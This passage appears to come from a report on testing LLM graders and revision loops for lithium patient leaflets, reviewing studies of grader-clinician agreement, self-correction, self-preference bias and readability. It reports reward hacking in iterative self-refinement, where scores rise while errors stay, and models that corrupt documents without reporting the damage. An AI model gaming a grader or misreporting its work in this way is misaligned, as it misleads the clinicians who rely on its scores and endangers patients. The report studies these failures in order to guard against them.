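An earlier study had found modest agreement between graders and specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs of answers, which came from two models in its own family, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When prompted to act as an expert, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and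 with the psychologists 64%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

Without the expert prompt, the figures were 64% and 60%. With 25 questions, a rise of four percentage points is a difference of one question, so this is no evidence that telling a grader to act as a clinician helps.

The written reasons are more useful than the percentages. The specialists looked for inaccuracies, harmful advice and gaps. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the reader what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised answers for following the instructions. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists preferred short and simple text.

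### Graders that agreed with clinicians

Other studies have found much closer agreement. OpenAI compared HealthBench's GPT-4.1 grader with physicians and reported that it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using the grader to decide whether a reply meets a criterion, but the check does not cover faults that the criteria leave out. It also tested only GPT-4.1, so any other grader needs its own check.

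Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how models reply to people with symptoms of psychosis. They turned published case descriptions into 16 messages, including one from a person who believes that hostile forces are trying to steal their powers, and collected replies from four models. They wrote seven yes/no criteria with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists, including whether the reply validates the delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two people applied the criteria to all 64 replies, making 448 judgements each, and then agreed on a final answer where they differed.

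| Grader | κ with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Majority vote of the three graders | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 0.68 |
| Kimi | 0.56 |

The panel did no better than its best member. Agreement with the human consensus also varied a lot between criteria. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help (κ of 1.00), and the panel nearly did (0.97). The panel's κ was only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the delusion.

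The perfect result is encouraging for leaflets because the grader had to notice an omission, in this case a missing referral. Graders often overlook omissions when the question is broad, but this criterion named exactly what to look for. The clinic could write an equally specific criterion for each safety-critical statement about lithium.

The main limitation is that the two human raters had no clinical training. Clinicians shaped the criteria, but the study doesn't show how closely the graders would match clinicians applying them. The results for each criterion are also uncertain because each is based on only 64 replies.

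The third favourable result concerns suicide risk. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025) created VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. One model plays users with preset levels of risk, and another grades the conversations with a rubric that clinicians and academic experts developed. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had clinicians rate conversations with the same rubric. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the grader and the clinicians' consensus.

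That does not make the grader better than a clinician, because a consensus is steadier than any one person's ratings, so agreement with it tends to be higher. The authors also work for Spring Health, which released the test. For a clinic, this is still better evidence than the psychosis study, because experienced clinicians did the rating.

### What the successful tests did differently

In all three favourable cases, experts helped write detailed criteria for a defined task. In the psychosis study, the team also tested its criteria on three extra messages and reworded any criteria that people disagreed on. Its graders belonged to different model families from the models that wrote the replies, and they answered one question at a time. Reese and colleagues contrast this with an earlier mental health study that used broad criteria and a ten-point scale and found very little agreement between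 graders and people.

Most of the unfavourable results came from general questions, such as how safe or accurate an answer is. But narrow questions are not enough by themselves. The CounselBench follow-up also used yes/no questions with definitions from clinicians, and its graders still did badly. Some of the faults they were asked to find, such as being judgemental or making unsupported assumptions, leave more to interpretation than a missing referral does. Most of the graders were also older than Gemini 2.5 Pro. No study has varied the wording, the model and the topic one at a time, so it is unclear how much each affects the results.

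If two clinicians disagree on a rubric line, the clinic should reword it before testing the grader. Otherwise, the test will measure the rubric's ambiguity.

### Averages that hide a lenient grader

A panel of graders can look reliable even when one member fails to detect safety problems. In *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026), GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each grader scored several qualities from 0 to 5, and a score below a set threshold counted as a failure.

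| Share of relevant messages marked as failures | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of a crisis | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Safety of advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

In one conversation, a user was holding blades. The chatbot replied warmly but gave no emergency contacts and did not involve a parent who was there. Gemini gave the reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling. The three graders' scores averaged above 3, so the reply did not count as a failure, for which the threshold was 2.5.

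If two graders give a dangerous reply 2 and the third gives it 5, the average is 3 and the reply passes, although two of the three graders failed it. Averaging cancels out random errors, but not one grader's consistent leniency about the most dangerous texts. For safety-critical criteria, the clinic should use the lowest score.

The three graders agreed most on whether a message showed a crisis at all, giving the same yes/no answer for 93% of messages. Keeman and Keeman describe this signal as usable now because it errs towards false alarms, but the comparison with a psychologist is less reassuring. The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of 173 messages. Claude missed 2 of the 12 (17%) and flagged 15 others, while GPT and Gemini each missed 3 (25%). Twelve cases are far too few to estimate these miss rates precisely.

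The study's human standard is limited because it rests on one psychologist, who helped design the scoring, and only about 11 of the scored messages concerned crisis handling. The authors also built the specialised grader that they recommend. They trained it towards a weighted blend of the three models' scores, adjusted with the psychologist's ratings, and acknowledge that its advantage over any single leading model holds "by construction". The three models' scores are enough to show the danger of averaging, without that grader or the psychologist's ratings.

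### Different kinds of harm and different languages

A grader that reliably spots violent content may not be reliable about advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six graders replies to about 350 requests. Most requests were for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance, and the rest concerned violence, self-harm and crime. The graders answered six yes/no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe and whether it contained enough warnings. The team then repeated the test with translations into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

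| Is the reply safe? | Raw agreement between graders | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and decisions | 74% to 79% | −0.04 to −0.01 |
| Violence, self-harm and crime | 90% to 92% | 0.42 to 0.61 |

For advice, the graders agreed about three-quarters of the time, which is no more than chance would produce. Some of the disagreement was about what "safe" means rather than about the facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the ground that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated areas, while the other graders accepted most of it. A clinic has to tell its grader which meaning of "safe" applies, since every leaflet about lithium gives some medical advice.

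The graders' safety verdicts also changed when the team rewrote the advice in a different style with the same content. The graders' agreement with their own verdicts, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku. Results from testing a grader on formal drafts may therefore not hold for a friendlier version of the same leaflet.

The researchers read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi. The model was better at identifying appropriate content than omissions, and often failed to detect missing warnings. In one case, it marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings but passed the English original, which lacked the same ones.

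The study had no human labels, so it can't show which grader was right. The translations came from Google Translate, so some differences may be translation errors. The published agreement figures for advice in French and Farsi are also identical in every column, which is probably a copying mistake. A clinic that publishes in eight languages still needs to test each one separately, because the miss rate in English may not apply to the others.

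### Leaflets that no clinician saw

A test can also mislead if someone filters the texts before the clinicians read them. Hata, Oami and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Commercially Available Large Language Models to Generate Information Leaflets*, generated leaflets on post-intensive care syndrome, the physical, mental and cognitive problems that can follow a stay in intensive care. Ten people, including doctors, other health workers and two people with no medical background, rated nine leaflets selected from an initial 72 texts. The average score was at least 6.8 out of 10 on every criterion, and no one identified harmful content.

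| Step | Texts left |
|---|---|
| Generate three texts for each combination of six models and four prompts | 72 |
| Remove 16 that were too short and 3 that did not mention the syndrome | 53 |
| Keep only the longest text from each combination | 21 |
| Keep four of the six models, and bring back one excluded text to fill a gap | 16 |
| Two emergency doctors remove seven more | 9 |

The two doctors also co-wrote the study. They removed leaflets that had too little information or used language better suited to professionals, and reported no critical errors that could harm patients or their families. Hata and colleagues say human evaluation takes a lot of time, and present the results as exploratory. Selecting leaflets this way is reasonable for finding a few good ones, but it can't show how often the models write bad ones.

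Doctors read 16 of the 72 texts and found no critical errors. No clinician reviewed the other 56, any of which could have contained a false statement or a dangerous omission. Of those 56, 38 had passed the screening for length and topic, but the team dropped them because a longer text existed or because it had stopped using the model that wrote them. If the 16 texts had been a random sample, the result would still have been consistent with a critical error rate of up to 17%. Even that limit does not apply, because the team had mostly picked the longest texts.

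GPT-4o also scored all 72 texts, but its scores don't fill the gap. They showed only limited agreement with people's scores on the nine leaflets that both had rated, and GPT-4o had written some of the texts itself.

The clinic could easily repeat this mistake with its own grader. If clinicians read only the leaflets that the grader rejects, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses. If they read only the best draft of each leaflet, they will learn little about the weaker drafts that an automated loop might release. The test sample has to come from all the drafts, before a grader, a length limit or a colleague has removed any.

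## Revising drafts and adding checks from outside the model

When the writer model revises a draft from the grader's comments, it fixes what they mention, such as a contradiction or an unexplained term. It leaves the faults the grader missed, including any false claim that both models treat as true. It also moves the text towards whatever the grader rewards, which may include length.

### Three rounds on the lithium leaflet

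In this invented example, the pass mark is 90 out of 100. The rubric covers, in general terms, whether the leaflet is accurate, clear and supportive. The first draft has no warning about ibuprofen and aspirin.

| Round | Score | Grader's comments | Serious faults in this version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | The two pages give different blood test intervals. "Toxicity" needs explaining. The opening is cold. | Contradictory intervals, no painkiller warning |
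| 2 | 82 | The signs of toxicity would be clearer as a list. The advice on stopping lithium appears twice. | No painkiller warning |
| 3 | 94 | None. The leaflet passes. | No painkiller warning, no exception to the rule on stopping |

The first revision helped by removing a contradiction that could have confused readers. The second did harm. One passage on stopping lithium gave the general rule, and another gave the exception for readers with signs of toxicity. The writer model merged them and kept only the general rule. The scores still rose from 68 to 82 to 94, so a manager who saw them would reasonably conclude that the leaflet had become safer with every round.

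### Early research on self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 attempted 200 school mathematics problems, reviewed its answers and then answered again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5, tested on the full set of 1,319 problems, was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

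A translation is closer to a leaflet, because it can be partly right. In their paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences into English, score their own translations and revise them for up to ten rounds. The loop kept a revision only if the model's own score rose. For translations from Yoruba, a human rater found no measurable improvement from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Gemini after ten rounds. GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale and its final ones by 14.6. The only human rater was a graduate student who marked 50 examples from each stage, but an automatic measure of translation quality gave similar results.

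One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Over two revisions it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated", but didn't fix the mistake. GPT-4's score for the sentence rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score began and ended at −11. Across the whole test, the translations became more fluent and easier to understand, so a reader might well have trusted the later versions more.

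*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) calls this growing gap between the grader's scores and human raters' scores "reward hacking".

### Whether newer models find their own errors

Newer models are better writers, but the ones tested in 2025 still gained little from revising on their own. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 hard questions in law, mathematics, the humanities and other fields. To pass, an answer had to meet every item on a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria. After answering, the models had four chances to revise.

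| Help during revision | Gemini 2.5 Pro, first answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro, after four revisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 29.5% | 75.8% |
| The criteria that its answer had failed | 29.5% | 94.7% |

Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8% without help and to 98.4% when told which criteria it had failed. So both models could make the corrections but didn't identify what needed correcting. In a further test, models that received feedback on only half of the checklist fixed most of what it covered and struggled with the rest. A clinic's grader also gives partial feedback whenever it misses a fault.

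A separate question is whether a model overlooks an error because the error is its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. The "blind spot" is the share of its ability to correct the error that a model loses when the error appears as its own:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own ÷ success rate when it is the user's)

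A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28 ÷ 0.80 = 65%. The average across 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot for these planted errors.

The result for real mistakes is less encouraging. Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, but attributed the errors to someone else. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge, and attributing an error to someone else does not provide it.

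In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with questions about medical images. Six small models each judged wrong answers in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the model had written it itself. At these ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. Hiding the answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated the original error, or made one compatible with it, 79% of the time.

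The team also ran a five-round loop in which the model's verdicts guided its revisions. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. Only 1.5% to 5.9% became correct. These rates won't carry over to the lithium leaflet, because reading images is harder for these models than reading a leaflet, but an error in the leaflet could also remain after revision and be approved.

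The plausibility of an error also affects whether a model corrects it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model changed its answer in 99% of trials when it saw an unrelated wrong answer that it had not written, but in only 75% when the wrong answer was hard to rule out. An outdated blood test interval is very plausible, so a model may be less likely to correct it.

Grading in a new conversation is still worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rate their work more leniently in the conversation that produced it than in a fresh one, and that more reasoning does not reliably remove the difference. The gain may be small, however. In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 documents and programs containing 150 planted errors. A fresh review did better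 than a second review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review there. The fresh review caught 48% of factual errors and only 19% of omissions. These rates are rough because Song later excluded one run whose records could not be verified.

### When revision helps

Revision works when the feedback contains something that the writer model did not have or did not use, such as a passage from a source, a failed test or a comment from a person. Xu and colleagues repeated their translation test with feedback from a program that had access to a correct translation. The program gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. The human score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 after one revision and −1 after two.

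A person can also supply local knowledge. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited model-written answers for cataract patients in India. Some answers told patients to fast, which is appropriate before a general anaesthetic but not a local one. When the doctors instructed the model instead of editing the text themselves, the researchers found five cases in which it did not follow the instructions as intended. Someone therefore has to check that the model made the requested corrections properly.

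Putting the information in the first instruction is better still. Huang, Chen and colleagues re-examined a task that requires a text to include a list of concepts. A published method had raised the success rate from 44% to 67% by having the model revise its work. When the team stated the requirement clearly in the first instruction, the model reached 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision then lowered this to 75.1%.

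### Outside checks and what each one catches

| Check | What it catches in the lithium leaflet | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A list of required statements, written before drafting | No painkiller warning, no exception to the rule on stopping | Errors in anything the list does not mention |
| Comparing every claim with a named, current source | "Ibuprofen is a safe choice", an old test interval | Omissions, and mistakes in the source itself |
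| Fixed rules for doses, units and telephone numbers | "4.0 to 10" instead of "0.4 to 1.0", an invented helpline | Correct figures in a misleading sentence |
| An expiry date tied to guideline changes | A leaflet that was right when the clinic released it | Faults present from the start |

None of these can replace the others. In the three-round example, a reviewer comparing the draft with the HSE booklet could have found every remaining sentence correct and still missed both serious faults, because they were omissions.

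### A list of required statements

A person should write the list from the official guidance before the writer model starts. Someone who has already read the draft may be influenced by it, and a list from a sibling model may omit the same warning as the draft. The clinic can turn each of its six safety-critical subjects into precise questions, such as "Does the leaflet tell readers to avoid over-the-counter ibuprofen and aspirin?" The exception to the rule on stopping needs its own question. Both the writer model and the grader should receive the list.

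Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, provide evidence that this precision helps. They had models grade 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one false, using the same rubric for both answers in a pair. With a detailed rubric, the models scored the correct answer higher in about 79% of the hardest pairs, counting a tie as half. When the team removed the criteria that named specific facts, that figure fell to 66%, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

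The same study shows that any list can miss errors. The researchers inserted one error into each of a set of answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical tests, without looking at the rubrics. The errors included wrong doses, missed drug interactions and omitted safeguards. Clinical reviewers examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in about 80% of their reviews they concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Both versions often received the same rubric score, particularly when nobody could have anticipated the relevant fact. Similarly, a lithium leaflet could contain every required statement but also say that readers may halve their dose in hot weather. To catch this, a checker has to examine every claim in the leaflet, including those that the list doesn't require.

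### Comparing claims with a source

The check splits the leaflet into single claims, then searches for a passage that supports or contradicts each one. *When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the reader and what they intend to do. For the lithium leaflet, the third question includes which country the reader is in, since Ireland's HSE and the UK's NHS differ on how urgently to act on signs of toxicity.

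The clinic can have the writer model attach an exact quotation from the source to each claim. A simple program then confirms that the quotation is in the source, which rules out invented quotations but doesn't show that the quotation supports the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 met the full standard 24.9% of the time, largely because it misquoted its sources. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but often included too little text to support the whole claim.

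Results from comparing text with a source vary greatly. *VeriFact* (2025) checked model-written summaries against patients' records. It agreed with clinicians on 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. This agreement is encouraging for a check with a known source, but it is a poor guide to how often the check misses unsupported sentences, because the records supported most sentences.

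In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a much harder version of the task. Clinicians had marked the errors in 540 model-written answers about mental health and prenatal care. For each claim, the system searched 30.3 million passages from medical papers and textbooks, and GPT-5.4 compared the claim with the ten most relevant passages.

| Which verdicts count as finding an error | Errors caught | Errors missed |
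|---|---|---|
| The passages contradict the claim | 17.0% | 83.0% |
| The above, or the passages contain no evidence | 33.9% | 66.1% |
| The above, or the passages conflict | 45.1% | 54.9% |

The published scores also imply that only about one flag in 18 was a real error on the strictest reading, and one in 33 on the loosest. On a smaller set that five clinicians had double-checked, about half of the flags were correct and the system caught 26% to 56% of errors. A clinic would therefore need to measure false alarms on its own leaflets before planning staff time to review flags.

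Some failures occurred because the search returned the wrong source, which might cover the general population when the claim was about pregnant women, or mention the right drug without addressing the claim. In other cases the system had useful evidence but misread it, overlooked the relevant passage, or gave a verdict that did not follow from its own reasoning. Even a correct source can be hard to apply, for example when the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen and the source gives the dose per kilogram of body weight. Larger models, more reasoning and a wider web search did not solve these problems.

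The lithium leaflet should be easier to check because the clinic can specify in advance which booklet to check it against. The same system caught 81.4% of false claims in SciFact, a set of expert-written scientific claims, where the collection held about 90% of the passages needed. With the booklet specified, the grader doesn't have to search for the source, but it can still misread it.

A narrower question may reduce misreading. Jin and colleagues had their models identify one visible detail that would separate the proposed answer from an alternative, then look for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. For a leaflet, a model could list the painkillers to avoid according to the booklet in one request, and according to the leaflet in another. The lists would differ if the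 leaflet left out a warning, and a person would then look at any difference. Nobody has tested this version on leaflets.

### Fixed rules and expiry dates

An ordinary program is better than a language model at checking exact figures. It can extract every number and unit from the leaflet and flag any that are not on an approved list. For lithium, the list would include the target blood level and the timing of blood samples. Telephone numbers should match the organisation's directory exactly. A rule could also require the leaflet to contain the word "ibuprofen", which would have caught the missing warning in the first round. A leaflet that said "ibuprofen is a safe choice" would also pass, so someone still has to check the meaning.

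Rules become less reliable when a program must interpret a sentence before applying them. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that breaks summaries into small facts, including a value and a time, and uses logic to compare each fact with the patient's record. Missing time details were among the system's common errors. A rule that checks for "every 3 to 6 months" therefore needs its own test, using reworded versions of the sentence.

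Guidance can change after a leaflet is released, so for each claim the clinic should record the source, its edition and the date of the last check. When the health service publishes a new edition, the clinic can then find every leaflet that relies on the old one and withdraw or recheck it. An expiry date alone is weaker, because if guidance changes in March and the leaflet expires in December, readers get outdated advice for nine months. An expiry date is still useful in case nobody notices the change.

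### Warnings lost during editing

The writer model can damage correct text each time it rewrites a draft. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with pairs of edits that should cancel out, so any difference from the original was damage. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merged them again.

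| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 4 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 93.5% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 90.1% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 89.3% | 71.5% |

These were the best of 19 models, and the average for all 19 was about 50% after 20 edits. The errors were few but severe, and the models did not report them. Most edits to a leaflet are much lighter than splitting and merging a ledger, so the loss per round should be smaller. But a leaflet has only a few safety-critical statements, and losing one could harm a reader.

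A document can pass an automatic check even if a model has removed or changed part of its text. In *TeXFix-Bench* (2026), models repaired faulty source files so that they would compile into finished documents. Depending on the model, 13.6% to 18.5% of successful repairs lost or altered a material part of the text.

### Running the loop

Two revisions are a sensible limit. In Lee and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 with precise feedback passed 81.7% of the questions after one revision, 94.3% after two and 98.4% after four, so most of the benefit came from the first two. If the lithium leaflet still fails after two revisions, a person should find out why. The cause may be an unclear criterion or a conflict between sources, which further rewriting will not resolve.

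The last check needs a grader that took no part in revision, preferably from another model family. It should receive only the leaflet, the list of required statements and the source, because earlier scores and comments could influence it. If it rejects the leaflet, its comments should go to a person, because sending them straight to the writer model would make the grader part of the revision loop and its next score less independent.

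Before release, someone should compare the first and last versions. A program can highlight every deletion, and the grader can answer the required-statement questions for both versions to reveal any change from yes to no. Asking a model whether the two versions are equivalent is a poor substitute. Laban and colleagues tried general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a grader, and none explained more than 25% of the variation in their detailed measure of damage.

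In the three-round example, this comparison would reveal the lost exception about stopping lithium but not the missing painkiller warning, which was absent from both versions, so the clinic also needs the list. For the few sentences that must not change, the clinic can also keep approved wording outside the loop. A program inserts that wording after the last revision, and a person then reads the finished leaflet to check that nothing else contradicts it.

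## Adapting the text to different readers

Readers of a lithium leaflet may include a lecturer, a 17-year-old, a father who reads Polish better than English and a woman frightened by her husband's last episode. A language model can rewrite the leaflet for each of them within a minute. But each rewrite is a new draft and can omit a warning that was in the approved version.

| What changes | Example for lithium | How a warning can get lost |
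|---|---|---|
| Reading level | "Toxicity" becomes "too much lithium in your blood" | The model drops an exception to keep a sentence short |
| Age | A version for teenagers | The model leaves out pregnancy as unsuitable |
| Language | A Polish translation | The word "not" disappears |
| Culture | A version for readers who fast during Ramadan | "Drink plenty of water" stays in, with no advice on daytime fasting |
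| Role | A version for relatives | It describes slurred speech but omits the instruction to stop the tablets |
| Emotional state | A gentler tone for a frightened reader | "Call 999" becomes "you may wish to seek help" |

### How the checking load grows

A leaflet written at four reading levels in six languages becomes 24 texts. If the grader checks each text for ten required statements, it has to make 240 checks instead of 10, and separate versions for patients and relatives would double that to 480. If each of the 24 texts has an independent 5% chance of losing a safety-critical statement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

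This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but whether they are depends on how the clinic produces the versions. If it simplifies the English text first and then translates each level, a warning missing from the simplest English version will be missing in all six languages. The clinic should therefore check the four English versions before it translates any of them. It still needs to check each translation afterwards, and to check all 24 versions again if the official guidance changes.

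### The Flesch-Kincaid formula

Reading level is the easiest of these features to measure. The usual measure is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the US school grade that a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Major US health organisations advise writing patient material at or below a grade 6 reading level (age 11 or 12), and grade 6 to 8 is a common target for public health text, according to *The Biased Oracle* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

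Here are three invented versions of the lithium warning about stopping:

- **Formal:** "Patients should not discontinue lithium abruptly without medical supervision, except when they experience symptoms of toxicity, in which case they should stop immediately and obtain emergency assistance."
- **Plain:** "Do not stop your lithium all at once. But if you have signs of lithium poisoning, stop taking it straight away. Then get emergency help."
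- **Shortened:** "Do not stop your lithium all at once."

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 27 | 1 | 59 | 10.53 + 25.79 − 15.59 | 20.7 |
| Plain | 25 | 3 | 36 | 3.25 + 16.99 − 15.59 | 4.7 |
| Shortened | 8 | 1 | 10 | 3.12 + 14.75 − 15.59 | 2.3 |

The plain version keeps both the rule and the exception and is far easier to read than the formal one. The shortened version scores even better, but only because it omits the exception for lithium poisoning. The readability formula doesn't measure meaning, so even the opposite instruction, "Stop your lithium all at once", scores 2.5, which is very easy.

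Readability formulas are a weak guide to how hard people find a text. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with human judgements and found that most, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with them. Language models did better, partly because their ratings reflected the background knowledge a text requires. But the best model's correlation was only 0.56, which corresponds to about 31% of the variation in people's judgements.

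A high reading grade is a good reason to look at a leaflet again, but readers may still not understand a leaflet with a low grade. The formula works only for English, so the clinic cannot use it to compare the English and Polish versions.

### What models write by default and on request

Yao and colleagues tested how far models adjust to a reader without being told what reading level to use. They wrote 156 prompts, each asking for a short speech that tells a patient about a diagnosis. The prompts varied the patient's age, sex, education, region of origin and diagnosis (obesity, pancreatic cancer, Alzheimer's disease or heart disease). GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 wrote at about grade 9 to 13 across five readability measures.

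Both models adapted their text to the patient's education. Claude's Flesch-Kincaid grade averaged 6.8 for patients with a high school diploma or less and 12.1 for those with a medical degree. GPT-4o's range was narrower, from 8.3 to 11.2. By this measure, Claude's text for the least educated readers was within the target range, so its overall average overstates how difficult that text was.

Newer models can write even harder text by default. In Barone, Di Serio and colleagues' *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (2026), answers from larger models such as GPT-5 and Claude reached a reading grade level of 16.9 to 17.6, compared with 11.5 to 12.5 for physicians' answers. Asking for an empathetic answer lowered the grade level of GPT-5's text by up to 6.9.

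Asking a model to write at a specific grade level often produces text that is simpler than requested. *REPQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 models to answer common patient questions at grade 6. On advice questions, 18 models wrote below that level, and the models' average grade levels ranged from 2.8 to 9.0.

Training can help a model match a requested reading level. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on instructions that named a target level. On three sets of medical text, its output was on average 2.00 grades away from the requested grade, compared with 2.36 for GPT-4. A leaflet requested at grade 6 could therefore still easily come out at grade 4 or 8. Two medical experts preferred the trained model's text to GPT-4's in 71.7% of comparisons.

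### What gets lost in simpler text

Simplifying a sentence can change its meaning. Tran and colleagues' model turned "increasing chest pain episodes" into "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", so a possible sign of heart disease became an injury. Experts also rated the model's simplified definitions as less accurate at grade 2 (4.25) than at grade 11 (4.90). Their ratings of GPT-4's definitions fell from 4.90 to 4.10.

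Qiu and colleagues measured this loss by training three small models to write more simply. The training rewarded text close to a grade 6 reading level with few medical terms and penalised trivial answers, but did not reward accuracy. The more effective of two training methods lowered the reading grade by 41% on average and the share of medical terms by 73%.

To measure accuracy, the team had GPT-4o-mini answer a multiple-choice question using only the generated text. This mostly tests whether the text still contains the necessary information.

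| Accuracy on questions asking for advice | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.3% | 85.5% |
| Asked for simple text | 73.0% | 69.8% |
| Trained to write simply | 64.8% | 75.5% |

Llama lost about 8 percentage points after training, and Qwen lost 10. But Qwen lost even more when the team only asked it for easier text, so a clinic that just changes its prompt can have the same problem.

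Lists are particularly likely to lose detail when text is simplified. In one answer about cholesterol drugs, the trained model named statins but merged several other types into one vague sentence. In a lithium leaflet, "ibuprofen, aspirin, celecoxib and diclofenac" could similarly become "some painkillers", which is easier to read but doesn't tell the reader which ones to avoid.

Revising a text repeatedly until it meets a readability target can encourage such losses. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (Kafle, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves trusted text about diabetes and uses GPT-4o-mini to simplify it. If the result is above a grade 6 reading level, the system identifies whether long sentences or difficult words are the main cause and has the model correct the text, up to three times. On 30 general questions, 29 answers met the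 target, and the average grade level was 4.3.

The system also uses about 30 fixed word swaps, which a person can inspect in advance. One replaces "glycated haemoglobin" with "blood sugar test". The new term is simpler but less precise, so a patient might confuse the laboratory test with a finger-prick test at home. Ten people rated the answers 4.76 out of 5 on average for ease of understanding, but the study did not test what they had understood or whether the simplified answers kept every warning.

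### Empathy and tone

Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Claude rate their own and each other's speeches from 1 to 3 for affective empathy, meaning how much a text shares and validates the patient's feelings.

| Grader | GPT-4o's speeches | Claude's speeches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.68 | 2.35 |
| Claude | 2.34 | 2.08 |

The scores in the table can be explained more simply by GPT-4o being the more lenient grader than by the paper's conclusion that GPT-4o inflates its own empathy scores and Claude deflates its own. GPT-4o scored its own speeches 0.34 points higher than Claude did, but it also scored Claude's speeches 0.26 points higher than Claude did. Self-preference could therefore explain less than 0.1 of a point, and both graders rated GPT-4o's speeches above Claude's.

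Four members of the research team then rated some of GPT-4o's speeches for patients with a high school education or less. GPT-4o gave the speeches significantly higher scores than they did in all four groups of patients, while Claude's scores were not significantly different from theirs.

The human raters also found less affective empathy in speeches to African women than in speeches to European women. Neither model's scores differed significantly between these groups. This is only weak evidence that the models missed a bias that people noticed, because both models' scores leaned in the same direction as the human ones and there were only ten speeches per group.

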